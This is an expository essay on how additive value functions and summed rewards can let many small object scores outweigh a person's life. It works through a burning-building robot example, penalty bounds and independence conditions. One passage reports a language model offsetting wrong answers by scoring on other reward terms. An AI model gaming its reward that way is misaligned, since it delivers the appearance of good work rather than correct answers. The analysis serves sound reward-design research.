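# When a sum of many small values outweighs a person: additive value functions and reward design

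## People, objects and the value function that adds them

An additive value function ranks outcomes by scoring each feature of an outcome separately, multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. Government analysts use such functions to compare public projects, and engineers use them to train robots and language models. Adding the scores also determines how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. When one feature is a person's survival and the others are ordinary objects, some number of objects will make up for the person's death.

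### The burning building

Suppose a robot reaches a burning building that holds one unconscious person and a storeroom of goods. It has time either to carry out the person or to protect the storeroom, and whatever it leaves will burn. Its designer gave it a score of 1,000 for a living person and 1 for each undamaged object.

If the storeroom holds 400 objects, carrying out the person scores 1,000 and saving the storeroom scores 400, so the robot carries out the person. If the storeroom holds 1,200 objects, saving it scores 1,200, so the robot leaves the person to die. The robot's choice changes only because there are more objects, since the person and each object are worth the same in both fires. At 1,000 objects the two options tie.

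The ranking of goods above people follows from the two numbers and the use of addition. The designer never wrote it as an instruction, and may have picked 1,000 because it looked safely large.

### What the formula commits its user to

An attribute is one feature of an outcome that the designer scores separately, such as whether the person survives or whether a particular vase is intact. With n attributes, the additive value function is

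V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the outcome's level on attribute i, vᵢ turns that level into a score, and the weight wᵢ is how much each unit of the score adds to total value. In the burning building, each vᵢ is 1 if the person or object survives and 0 otherwise. The person's weight is 1,000 and each object's weight is 1.

The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which explains to officials how to compare options when their objectives conflict, uses the same formula as its standard one. By convention, the scores usually run from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1. If the robot's weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the person has about 0.71 of the total with 400 objects and about 0.45 with 1,200. The person still has 1,000 times the weight of any single object, but in the second fire the objects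 together have more than half the total.

That ratio is an exchange rate, the amount of one good that exactly makes up for losing a unit of another. Losing one unit of score on attribute i lowers V by wᵢ, and gaining k units on attribute j raises V by k times wⱼ. The two changes cancel when k = wᵢ/wⱼ, which is 1,000 for the person and the objects. Making up for a loss on one attribute with gains on others is called compensation, and an additive function allows it without limit as long as further gains are available.

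The exchange rate between people and objects is constant, so the thousandth object counts for as much as the first. It is also finite whenever both weights are above zero. A designer could avoid having an exchange rate by setting the weight of objects to zero, but then the robot would have no reason to save the storeroom even when there were no people in the building.

### Why a reward function is a value function

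In reinforcement learning a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The reward is the score it receives at a single step. The return is the sum of its rewards over a whole run:

G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

The designer often discounts later rewards, multiplying the second by a number γ between 0 and 1, the third by γ², and so on. The learning algorithm looks for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest average return.

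Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the return is what utility theorists call a utility function, and that control engineers call its negative the cost. When a reward has several terms, the designer adds twice, first across attributes within each step and then across steps. A robot that earned a point for each undamaged object every minute, instead of once at the end, would be rewarded for the same vase many times.

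A reward function gives a return to every possible course of events, so it ranks every pair of them, including pairs that nobody considered. The designer may have meant the 1,000 points as a strong hint to look for people rather than a statement of values, but the algorithm has only the numbers to work with.

Hints are common. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning, and judged that 13 of them included rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One penalised changing lanes. That penalty is added to the other terms in the sum, so it counts against changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Some methods of adding hints provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers with hints that Knox and colleagues examined most closely discussed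 such a guarantee.

Leaving something out of a reward function is also a way of valuing it, because it gets a weight of zero. If a car's reward has a term for progress but none for passenger comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly.

### Lotteries and expected utility

So far we have assumed that the robot knows what each action would bring about, but usually it would not. It might have a 90% chance of getting the person out alive. The choice is then between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The usual rule is to compare their expected utilities, found by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. With the robot's values, a 90% chance of rescuing the person is worth 900, which is more than saving 400 objects for certain but less than saving 950.

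The standard justification for averaging in this way is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, called axioms.

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is doubtful that everyone must have a view on which is better. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay for a series of trades that left them with what they started with and less money.

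Under the independence axiom, people choosing between two lotteries should ignore what the lotteries have in common. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* with two coins that have the same bias. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the bias and however they feel about chocolate.

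Continuity is the axiom that matters most when lives are at stake. It requires that, for any three outcomes ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the worst outcome is death, the middle one is life as it is, and the best one is life as it is plus $10. Many people say that no odds would persuade them to risk their life for $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry observes, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the tiny chance of being killed by a car.

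The example shows that people behave as continuity would lead us to expect, but not that it would be irrational to behave otherwise. Stefánsson adds, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, that people may not think of the danger as they step off the kerb. The robot's scores determine exactly how much risk to the person it will accept to save a vase. The robot is indifferent between saving the person for certain while losing one vase, and taking a gamble that has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing both and otherwise saves both.

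Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Scores of 10,000 and 10 would have led the robot to the same choices as 1,000 and 1.

The theorem assigns one number to each complete outcome, and that number need not be a sum of numbers for the outcome's parts. A designer could give 400 undamaged objects a utility of 400 and 1,200 undamaged objects a utility of 450, and still satisfy all four axioms.

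Adding value over time requires a further assumption. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences fit a summed reward, possibly discounted, if and only if they satisfy a fifth axiom in addition to the other four. In its simplest form, without discounting, the fifth axiom applies when two possible histories are equally likely and an event will be added to the start of one of them. The person must not care which history gets the event. Someone who wants a left shoe only if a right shoe follows violates this axiom, because the value of the first shoe depends on what comes after it. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh had reached a closely related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), where a plain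 sum of rewards is enough only for preferences that meet an extra additivity condition.

### Three things that could be wrong

Most people will think the robot should not have left the person for 1,200 objects. It is less obvious what the mistake was, and there are at least three candidates.

Perhaps the designer was right to add the values but chose the wrong weights. If the person were worth a million points, 1,200 objects would total far less. Knox and colleagues take this view of fuel costs in driving. A term for saving fuel could in principle discourage a car from accelerating to avoid a collision, but they expect a correctly weighted term to have a negligible effect, because avoiding collisions is worth so much more. On this view, trading one true goal against another is not a defect, since it can raise the total.

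Perhaps the attributes should not be added. A crate in the storeroom might contain medicine that only this person needs. It is valuable if the person lives and close to worthless otherwise, so any single weight will be wrong in one of the two cases. According to the Government Analysis Function, the additive formula is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria stays the same whatever happens on a third, and a stakeholder who answers "it depends" to a question about trade-offs is a warning sign. Where there is risk, adding requires a stronger condition, additive independence, which concerns how people feel about attributes that tend to occur together.

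The last possibility is that no finite exchange rate between a person and ordinary objects is acceptable. If so, valuing a person at a million points is the same mistake as valuing them at a thousand, though it takes more objects to outweigh the person. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) formalize this idea in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They suppose an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. These preferences violate continuity, so representing them requires a list of numbers rather than a single number. The numbers are compared in order, with the second considered only when the first is tied, which gives safety strict priority.

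An objective can also avoid setting an exchange rate by leaving some outcomes unranked. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that people are sometimes torn between objectives they cannot trade off at all, and that a system's objective should be able to leave two outcomes unranked in high-stakes decisions. This gives up completeness, whereas strict priority gives up continuity, and both are incompatible with a single summed reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward function can encode only goals that are free of incomparable and incommensurable values.

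All three diagnoses are consistent with the robot's behaviour in one fire, so asking the critic what would resolve the objection can help distinguish them. A critic who would be satisfied with a high enough weight on a person objects to the weight. One who first wants to know what is in the crates doubts that the values add. One who still objects when a person is worth a billion points, because a storeroom of two billion objects would outweigh them, rejects any exchange rate between people and objects.

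### Why designers add anyway

Analysts still add values partly because the alternatives are harder to use. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, gave analysts procedures that handle risk and allow attributes to interact. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* describes this approach as well regarded but relatively complex, best left to specialists on major projects, and recommends the weighted sum for most purposes. The manual acknowledges that trade-offs may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central. But it finds that methods that don't let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another are "not very effective in distinguishing between options" in real applications.

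A sum is also easy to inspect. Its weights are written down, so other people can audit and challenge them. Refusing to write down weights does not get rid of them. Bowling and colleagues mention an automated taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Any speed it drives at strikes some balance between the three, and if its designer has put numbers on them, other people can at least ask the designer to defend those numbers.

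Weighted sums also suit optimisation, because standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the expected value of a single number, and a weighted sum turns any collection of goals into one. If the behaviour looks wrong, the designer changes a weight and trains again. Knox and colleagues asked the researchers behind the driving papers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had written a linear reward and adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

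The practice has carried over to language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training models by reinforcement learning, describes a reward that adds scores for correctness and grounding and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. This reward was easy to reason about and tune, and it produced better behaviour than rewarding correctness alone. But the model could make up for wrong answers by scoring well on the other terms, which counted whether or not the answer was correct.

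Some recent work keeps the sum but tries to choose its terms and weights more systematically. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from a plain-language description of the task, derive measurable outcomes from its objectives, and choose some of them as reward terms. They then fit the weights by asking people which of two courses of events they prefer. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of terms times a logarithmic factor, so a non-expert could plausibly answer them all.

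## How a sum of small terms grows past any fixed weight

The weights set only what one object is worth relative to one person, however the designer chose them. The objects' total also depends on how many objects there are, how many features of each one earn points, and how often the robot collects them. The person's 1,000 points count for less when the robot's choice brings a risk of death instead of certain death. Any of these factors can reverse the robot's choice even if the weights stay the same.

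### Count

The storeroom outweighed the person only because it held 1,200 objects. Unless someone has defined what counts as an object, a box of 1,200 screws would outweigh the person too, though the designer may have been thinking of furniture and vases. With the same reward function, a robot that behaved sensibly in flats with a few hundred possessions could leave people to die in a warehouse.

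### Splitting

In the earlier case with 400 objects, the robot carried out the person. Suppose the designer now decides that "undamaged" is too crude and gives each object one point for being undamaged, one for being clean and one for being in its place. An object that escapes the fire then earns 3 points, so the same 400 objects are worth 1,200 and the robot saves the storeroom instead of the person.

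Each of these features is reasonable, since a vase can be undamaged but dirty, or clean but in the wrong room, and a tidying robot should respond to the difference. But a burnt vase is neither undamaged nor clean nor in its place, so losing one in a fire subtracts three points. The designer meant to describe each object in more detail but accidentally tripled its value. Dividing the original point among the three features would have avoided this.

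Overlapping attributes have the same effect, and they are easier to miss because no one has deliberately split an attribute. If one engineer adds a term for undamaged objects and another adds a term for the value of the stock, a burnt crate counts under both. Knox and colleagues list redundant attributes, meaning two or more that measure the same outcome, among eight sanity checks for reward functions. They treat redundancy as a warning, not as proof of a fault. That seems right, since overlapping terms do no harm if their combined weight is what the designer intended. But someone has to work out that combined weight, and people who set weights by hand tend to give an attribute more total weight after splitting it.

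### Duration

Suppose the designer pays 1,000 points once, when the person is out of the building, but pays for objects as the robot goes along, at 0.1 points per undamaged object per time step. A tenth of a point looks even safer than a whole one. But the payments continue, and with a discount factor of 0.99 each object brings in

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points.

Together, the 400 objects are worth 4,000 points, four times the person's value of 1,000. Their running total passes 1,000 after 29 steps, or under half a minute at one step per second.

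The mistake is to give the reward for a person once and the reward for an object at every step. A rescued person stays alive just as a rescued vase stays undamaged. If the designer had rewarded both at every step and kept the ratio at 1,000 to 1, the person would have counted for 100 points a step and 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the objects.

The exchange rate between objects and a person depends on settings that seem unrelated to people. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 makes each object worth 100 points, so 11 objects outweigh the person. Halving the step length while keeping the same discount rate per second roughly doubles the objects' total. Knox and colleagues ask researchers to publish the discount factor and step length along with the reward function, because leaving them out may mean nobody thought about them. Without both settings, a reader who sees 1,000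 for a person and 0.1 for an object cannot work out the exchange rate.

### Risk

So far the robot has left the person to certain death. Suppose instead that it can either rescue the person immediately and with certainty, losing 400 objects, or shut the storeroom's fire doors first. Shutting the doors saves every object, but the delay gives the person a probability p of dying. If each object is worth one point, counted once, shutting the doors first gains 400 points and loses 1,000 × p on average, so the robot does it whenever the risk of death is below 40%.

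In the original fire, the robot chose the person with these same scores and the same 400 objects. Over 100 such fires, with a 39% risk in each, the robot would save 40,000 objects and about 39 people would die. A designer who tests only whether the robot would abandon someone outright will approve this reward function, even though it produces bad trade-offs with far fewer objects than it would take to outweigh the person.

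### Combining the four routes

All four cases fit one inequality. The objects win when

n · k · w · D > p · W

Here n is the number of objects, k is the number of features scored on each, w is the weight of each feature, and W is the weight of the person. D is the duration multiplier, which is 1 for a one-off reward and 1/(1 − γ) for a reward that recurs forever with discount factor γ. The probability p is the extra risk of death from saving the objects. The inequality assumes that the robot always succeeds in saving them; if it succeeded only half the time, the left side would halve.

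| Case | n | k | w | D | p | Objects' side | Person's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Splitting | 400 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Duration | 400 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk | 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 400 | 390 |
| Splitting, duration and risk | 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 120 | 100 |

Because the factors multiply, none of them has to be large. In the last row, four objects are enough to justify a 10% risk to someone's life. A designer who checked the features, the reward schedule and the risk one at a time could easily approve each one.

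### How large a weight would be enough

The simplest remedy is to raise W. Whether this works depends on what we can assume about the other quantities. Suppose there are never more than N objects, K features per object and a duration multiplier of Dₘₐₓ. Suppose also that whenever two options differ in their risk to the person, they differ by at least pₘᵢₙ. The objects' side can then never exceed N·K·w·Dₘₐₓ, and the person's side can never fall below pₘᵢₙ·W, so the objects never win if

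W > N·K·w·Dₘₐₓ / pₘᵢₙ

If 1,200 objects are worth one point each, awarded once, a robot with a weight W of one million would still accept a risk of death of just under 0.12% to save them. To rule out every risk down to one in a million, W has to exceed 1.2 billion. If the designer also scores three features of each object and awards 0.1 points for each feature at every step, the figure rises to 36 billion.

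Even these weights protect the person only within the assumed limits. With W at 1.2 billion, adding a 1,201st object makes a one-in-a-million risk worth taking. Whatever W is, the objects outweigh the risk to the person once n exceeds p·W/(k·w·D), which is always finite. Some W is therefore large enough for any given storeroom, but if nothing limits n, no finite W protects the person in every storeroom. Arbitrarily small risks cause the same problem, since a single object, rewarded once, outweighs any risk below w/W.

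Real storerooms are finite, so a designer can calculate a sufficient weight for a particular one, but only if they know its limits in advance, including how many screws it holds. Capping the objects' total value would build a limit into the value function.

### Large weights and strict priority

Once W exceeds the bound, the robot in effect gives the person strict priority (lexicographic order) and considers the objects only to break ties. Raising W that far is therefore no milder than imposing strict priority directly. For example, a robot with a W just above 1.2 billion would let all 1,200 objects burn to lower the person's risk of death by one in a million.

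Operations researchers use this equivalence in the other direction, starting with goals in strict order and looking for weights that let single-objective software solve the problem. According to *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016), Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) gave two ways to construct such weights. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (Letsios, Misener and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to pick a number B and give the goals weights of 1, B, B² and so on, from the least important upwards. In theory B must be "sufficiently large", but in that paper's scheduling problems a B of 2 was enough for the test cases that the software solved in time, so the weights need not always be very large.

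*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems with a Single Upper-Level Variable* (2025) gives an explicit bound for linear programs, which are problems whose goals and constraints are all weighted sums. The bound is three times the largest total coefficient size of any goal, multiplied by a number calculated from the constraints. In the burning building, the objects' coefficients total 1,200 and the constraint number is 1, so a W of 3,600 is enough when the choice is between certain rescue and certain death. Direct calculation shows that any W above 1,200 is enough, so the general bound is higher than this case requires.

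The proof depends on the coefficients being whole numbers, because it then needs to consider only whole-number changes of plan up to a certain size. Any such change that affects the top goal changes it by at least 1, while the lower goals can change only by a limited amount. These conditions correspond to a smallest relevant risk and a largest possible total for the objects. The strict priority that Shakerinava and colleagues formalize generally meets neither condition, because it covers every probability p of the unsafe outcome above zero. Since there is no smallest p, a finite weight W cannot reproduce this priority.

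Weights also grow quickly when there are many goals. *Pareto-Optimal Linear Programming* (2025) describes problems of matching n items with n others in which the first weight must be at least (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ times the last to produce a particular efficient solution, one where no goal can be improved without worsening another. This ratio is 256 for n = 5 and about 387 million for n = 10. Weights this large cause numerical trouble because solvers allow small violations of the constraints, which the weights can turn into large gains.

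### Penalties that guarantee safe policies

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually express the person's weight as a penalty for reaching an unsafe state, and ask how large it must be before the best policy avoids such states. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, call their answer the minmax penalty. Its size is normally

(highest reward − lowest reward) × longest expected run / controllability

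The rewards are the task's rewards per step, and the longest expected run is the highest average number of steps any policy could take to finish. For each pair of policies, there is a starting point from which their chances of ending safely differ most. Controllability is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. The numerator limits the total task reward, and the denominator has the same role as pₘᵢₙ. If 1,200 objects each add 0.1 to the reward per step, the longest expected run is 50 steps and controllability is 0.01, the penalty is 600,000.

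Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that any larger penalty makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards. The proof assumes that there is no discounting, an optimal policy always finishes, unsafe states end the run and controllability is above zero. They also state that any smaller penalty fails. That is too strong as a general claim, because a task that rewards only finishing safely may need little or no penalty.

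A designer will rarely know these quantities in advance, so the algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the agent's highest and lowest expected returns. Unlike a fixed penalty of 1,000, this estimate can grow with the rewards on offer. The algorithm leaves out controllability and relies on the estimate growing when the agent enters unsafe states. In a simulated navigation task, agents trained this way failed much less often than agents trained by standard methods, including two with explicit cost limits, but earned lower returns.

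The method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby and suggest giving different harms different fractions of the penalty. Some finite number of broken vases would then again count as much as hitting one baby.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for harm, which often comes well after the choice that made it inevitable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is going too fast to stop. If smoke kills the person in the burning building 500 steps after the robot turns away, a penalty of 1,000 points is worth only about 6.6 when the robot makes its choice, less than the 10 points from a single object at 0.1 points per step.

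Thomas and colleagues considered a world without chance, in which harm follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable and the agent then pays a penalty C at every step forever. They proved that the agent will choose safe actions if

C > (rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ)/γᴴ − rₘₐₓ

where rₘₐₓ and rₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest rewards per step. The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action, which is the highest reward until the harm and the penalty ever after, with the worst case for a safe one, which is the lowest reward forever. With 400 objects at 0.1 points each, rewards run from 0 to 40 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 4.2 if harm comes within 10 steps, 69 if it comes within 100 and 6,050 if it comes within 500.

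Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is always enough if the world is deterministic, rewards are bounded and there is a limit on how long an inevitable failure can take. In one simulation, a satellite earned at most 1 point per step for staying near its target position, and making every optimal choice safe required a penalty of 111. They advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. In the fire, the robot would lose its points as soon as it could no longer reach the person.

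A penalty is much less useful when the designer will accept some risk but wants to limit it. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the agent always takes a dangerous action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so it may take the action with any frequency, including one above the limit.

Agents that act partly at random are harder still to control with penalties. Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for varying its actions, which helps it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an agent has some chance of taking every action, so no finite penalty eliminates the unsafe ones. A large enough penalty makes the agent's most likely action safe, but the penalty needed grows with the bonus.

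Designers also have practical reasons to avoid very large penalties. According to *CSPO* (2026), large penalties can make training updates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a range of penalties in a small grid world with a pool of lava, agents with larger penalties took longer to learn. These effects push designers towards the smallest penalty that works, which leaves little margin if the building holds more objects than they expected.

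## When values may be added

Raising the person's weight does not help if the scores should not be added at all. Scores should be added only when the value of each attribute does not depend on the others. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, warn that criteria without this independence can be "a serious trap for the unwary analyst". Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly, and set out to define it exactly. The definition depends on whether the outcomes are certain or are lotteries.

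### Trade-offs between certain outcomes

Suppose the robot knows the outcome of each action. An outcome can be written as (y, z), where y gives the levels of a chosen set of attributes and z the levels of all the rest. The chosen set is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of (y, z) against (y′, z) is the same for every z. People can then compare outcomes that differ only in the chosen attributes without knowing the levels of the others.

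The crate of medicine that only the trapped person needs fails this condition, because it is worth more than a vase if the person lives and less if the person dies.

Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every set of them is preferentially independent of the rest. The economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1960 that this guarantees an additive value function if there are at least three attributes, each of them matters, and levels and preferences vary continuously. Conversely, an additive value function implies mutual preferential independence, because when two outcomes share the same level on an attribute, that attribute adds the same amount to both sums and cancels out of the comparison.

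The theorem requires at least three attributes because, with only two, there is no other attribute that could affect the trade-off between them. Preferential independence then means only that the ranking of levels on each attribute stays the same whatever the level of the other, which is not enough to guarantee that the values can be added.

The theorem requires continuous levels, so it does not cover the robot's case, where the designer gave each attribute only two levels. It would cover a description that included degrees of injury to the person and degrees of damage to each object. Additivity needs stronger conditions when attributes have finitely many levels, and Fishburn (1970) treats that case in a separate chapter of *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

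One person and 400 objects make 401 attributes, which have about 5 × 10¹²⁰ subsets, far too many to check individually. The economist W. M. Gorman found a way to avoid this in 1968. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) restates his theorem. Suppose two sets of attributes overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of everything outside it. Then the same holds for their union, for their intersection, for the part of each that lies outside the other, and for those two parts together.

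A designer can therefore pair the person with each object in turn and check that the trade-off between injury to the person and damage to that object doesn't depend on the state of anything else. If {person, vase} and {person, lamp} both pass, so do {vase, lamp} and {person, vase, lamp}. Combining pairs in this way eventually covers every subset, so the designer needs 400 checks.

### The coin-flip test

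When outcomes are uncertain, utilities add only under the stronger condition of additive independence. The standard test compares two lotteries, each settled by one toss of a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Person alive, objects intact | Person dead, objects destroyed |
| Lottery B | Person alive, objects destroyed | Person dead, objects intact |

The person has a 50% chance of survival in both lotteries, and so do the objects. The lotteries differ only in whether the person and the objects survive together. With 400 objects and the robot's original scores, lottery A is worth half of 1,400 plus half of 0, which is 700. Lottery B is worth half of 1,000 plus half of 400, which is also 700. Changing the weights would change both totals equally, so every additive function gives A and B the same value.

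Indifference to all such pairs is also enough to make utility additive. To see why, let u(x, y) be the utility of an outcome in which the person's condition is x and the objects' condition is y, and pick any reference outcome (x₀, y₀). Compare a coin flip between (x, y) and (x₀, y₀) with a coin flip between (x, y₀) and (x₀, y). Each attribute has the same probabilities in both, so someone whose preferences are additively independent is indifferent:

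½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y)

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)]

The first term on the right depends only on the person and the bracket depends only on the objects, so the utility is a sum. With more attributes, the proof separates them one at a time in the same way. Unlike Debreu's theorem, Fishburn's doesn't require continuity or a third attribute, so it applies directly to a robot that classifies people as alive or dead and objects as intact or destroyed.

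It assumes that every combination of levels is a possible outcome. In the original fire, only two outcomes can occur, because the robot saves either the person or the storeroom, and any two utilities can be written as a sum. Additivity becomes a substantive assumption when the designer wants one function to also cover other fires, including those in which everything survives or nothing does.

Many people will not be indifferent between A and B. Anyone who values the objects only because somebody can use them will prefer A, since in B the objects survive exactly when their user does not. Others might prefer B. If the storeroom holds family photographs, relatives may care about them more when the person in them has died.

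Fishburn compares two gambles on income over two years. The first pays either $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both, depending on a coin flip. The second pays $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, and the coin decides the order. He suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble because it guarantees one good year. He thought indifference between such gambles was more plausible when the attributes are different in kind. But a storeroom's usefulness can depend on a person's survival, even though the two are very different in kind.

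The fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues needed for summed rewards is a similar coin-flip test, but with moments in time instead of attributes. Shakerinava and colleagues give a version with discounting, in which the coin lands heads with probability 1/(1 + γ). The agent must be indifferent between two gambles. In the first, heads gives an event followed by history 1, and tails gives history 2 alone. The second gamble swaps the two histories. With a discount factor of 0.99, the coin lands heads about 50.25% of the time. This slight bias makes up for the event delaying the history that follows it.

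### Utilities that multiply

Someone who fails the coin-flip test can still have a fairly simple utility function. An attribute is utility independent if preferences between lotteries over that attribute alone do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, someone who prefers A to B can still have the same preferences between lotteries over the objects whatever happens to the people.

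Suppose there are at least three attributes, and one of them is utility independent of the rest. Suppose also that each pair made up of this attribute and one other is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. According to Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, the utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁u₁)(1 + K·k₂u₂) … (1 + K·kₙuₙ)

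Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and everything else at its worst. The number K is chosen so that the best overall outcome has a utility of 1.

If the kᵢ add up to exactly 1, the function is additive. If they add up to less than 1, K is positive and the attributes are worth more together than separately, as with a person and the tools that person uses. If they add up to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes partly replace one another. For two attributes, multiplying out the brackets gives

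u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂·u₁u₂

The last term is the interaction. In the coin-flip test, the expected utilities of lotteries A and B differ by exactly half of this term.

The method in Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes, which is few enough to check. Keeney applied it to a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport. He also worked with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Her two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was missing and the percentage that went out of date. He verified that each was utility independent of the other and derived a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

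A value function needs more scaling constants when it allows more general interactions between attributes. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers allowed the three attributes to interact in every combination, which required eight scaling constants. The number doubles with each further attribute, so ten attributes would need about a thousand.

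A compromise that takes less work is to score interacting attributes together and then add across groups. Suppose the values of some chairs and a tablecloth both depend on whether there is a table, but the chairs and the cloth do not affect each other. The designer can add the score for the table and chairs to the score for the table and cloth, then subtract the score for the table alone so that it counts only once. Fishburn proved that such a sum is valid exactly when people are indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group's outcomes the same probabilities. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus, 2013) represents this kind of independence as a network. In the example, lines would join the table to the chairs and to the cloth, but no line would join the chairs to the cloth.

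A multiplicative function does not necessarily protect the person. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 1 if the person dies and everything burns. The utility doubles if the person lives and doubles for every 1,000 intact objects. With 400 objects, lottery A has an expected utility of about 1.82 and lottery B about 1.66, so a robot with these values prefers A. But in the fire with 1,200 objects, rescuing the person gives a utility of 2 and saving the storeroom gives about 2.30, so the robot leaves the person. The two options tie at 1,000 objects, as they did when the scores were added.

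Taking logarithms turns a product of positive factors into a sum without changing the order of the outcomes. Such a product therefore ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as some additive function would, although the two functions treat gambles differently. So we cannot infer anything about how many objects would outweigh the person from a preference for A over B.

### Objects that need someone to use them

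The ranking does change if the interaction is strong enough to make the objects worthless when nobody is alive. Let x be 1 if the person lives and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of intact objects. The designer could replace 1,000x + n with

V = 1,000x + n·x

An object now adds its point to the score only if the person survives. Saving the objects and leaving the person behind scores 0, however many objects the storeroom holds, while carrying the person out scores 1,000. This is a limiting case of the two-attribute formula, in which all of the objects' value comes from the interaction.

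This protection holds only when saving the objects means certain death for the person. In the earlier example, the robot can shut the storeroom's fire doors first, which saves every object but gives the person a probability p of dying. Rescuing the person immediately scores 1,000. Shutting the doors first scores (1 − p)(1,000 + n) on average, where n is the number of objects, and this is higher whenever p is below n/(1,000 + n). With 400 objects, the robot accepts a risk of death of up to about 29%, compared with 40% under additive scores. The limit rises to about 55% with 1,200 objects and 99% with 99,000. With enough objects, the robot would accept any risk below 100%.

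Other survivors weaken the repair further. Suppose ten more people are safely outside and could use the objects. Each living person is worth 1,000 points, and each intact object is worth 1 point as long as anyone is alive. The total is 11,000 if the robot rescues the eleventh person and 10,000 + 1,200 = 11,200 if it saves 1,200 objects. The robot therefore leaves the eleventh person to die, and the difference is 200 points, as in the original fire.

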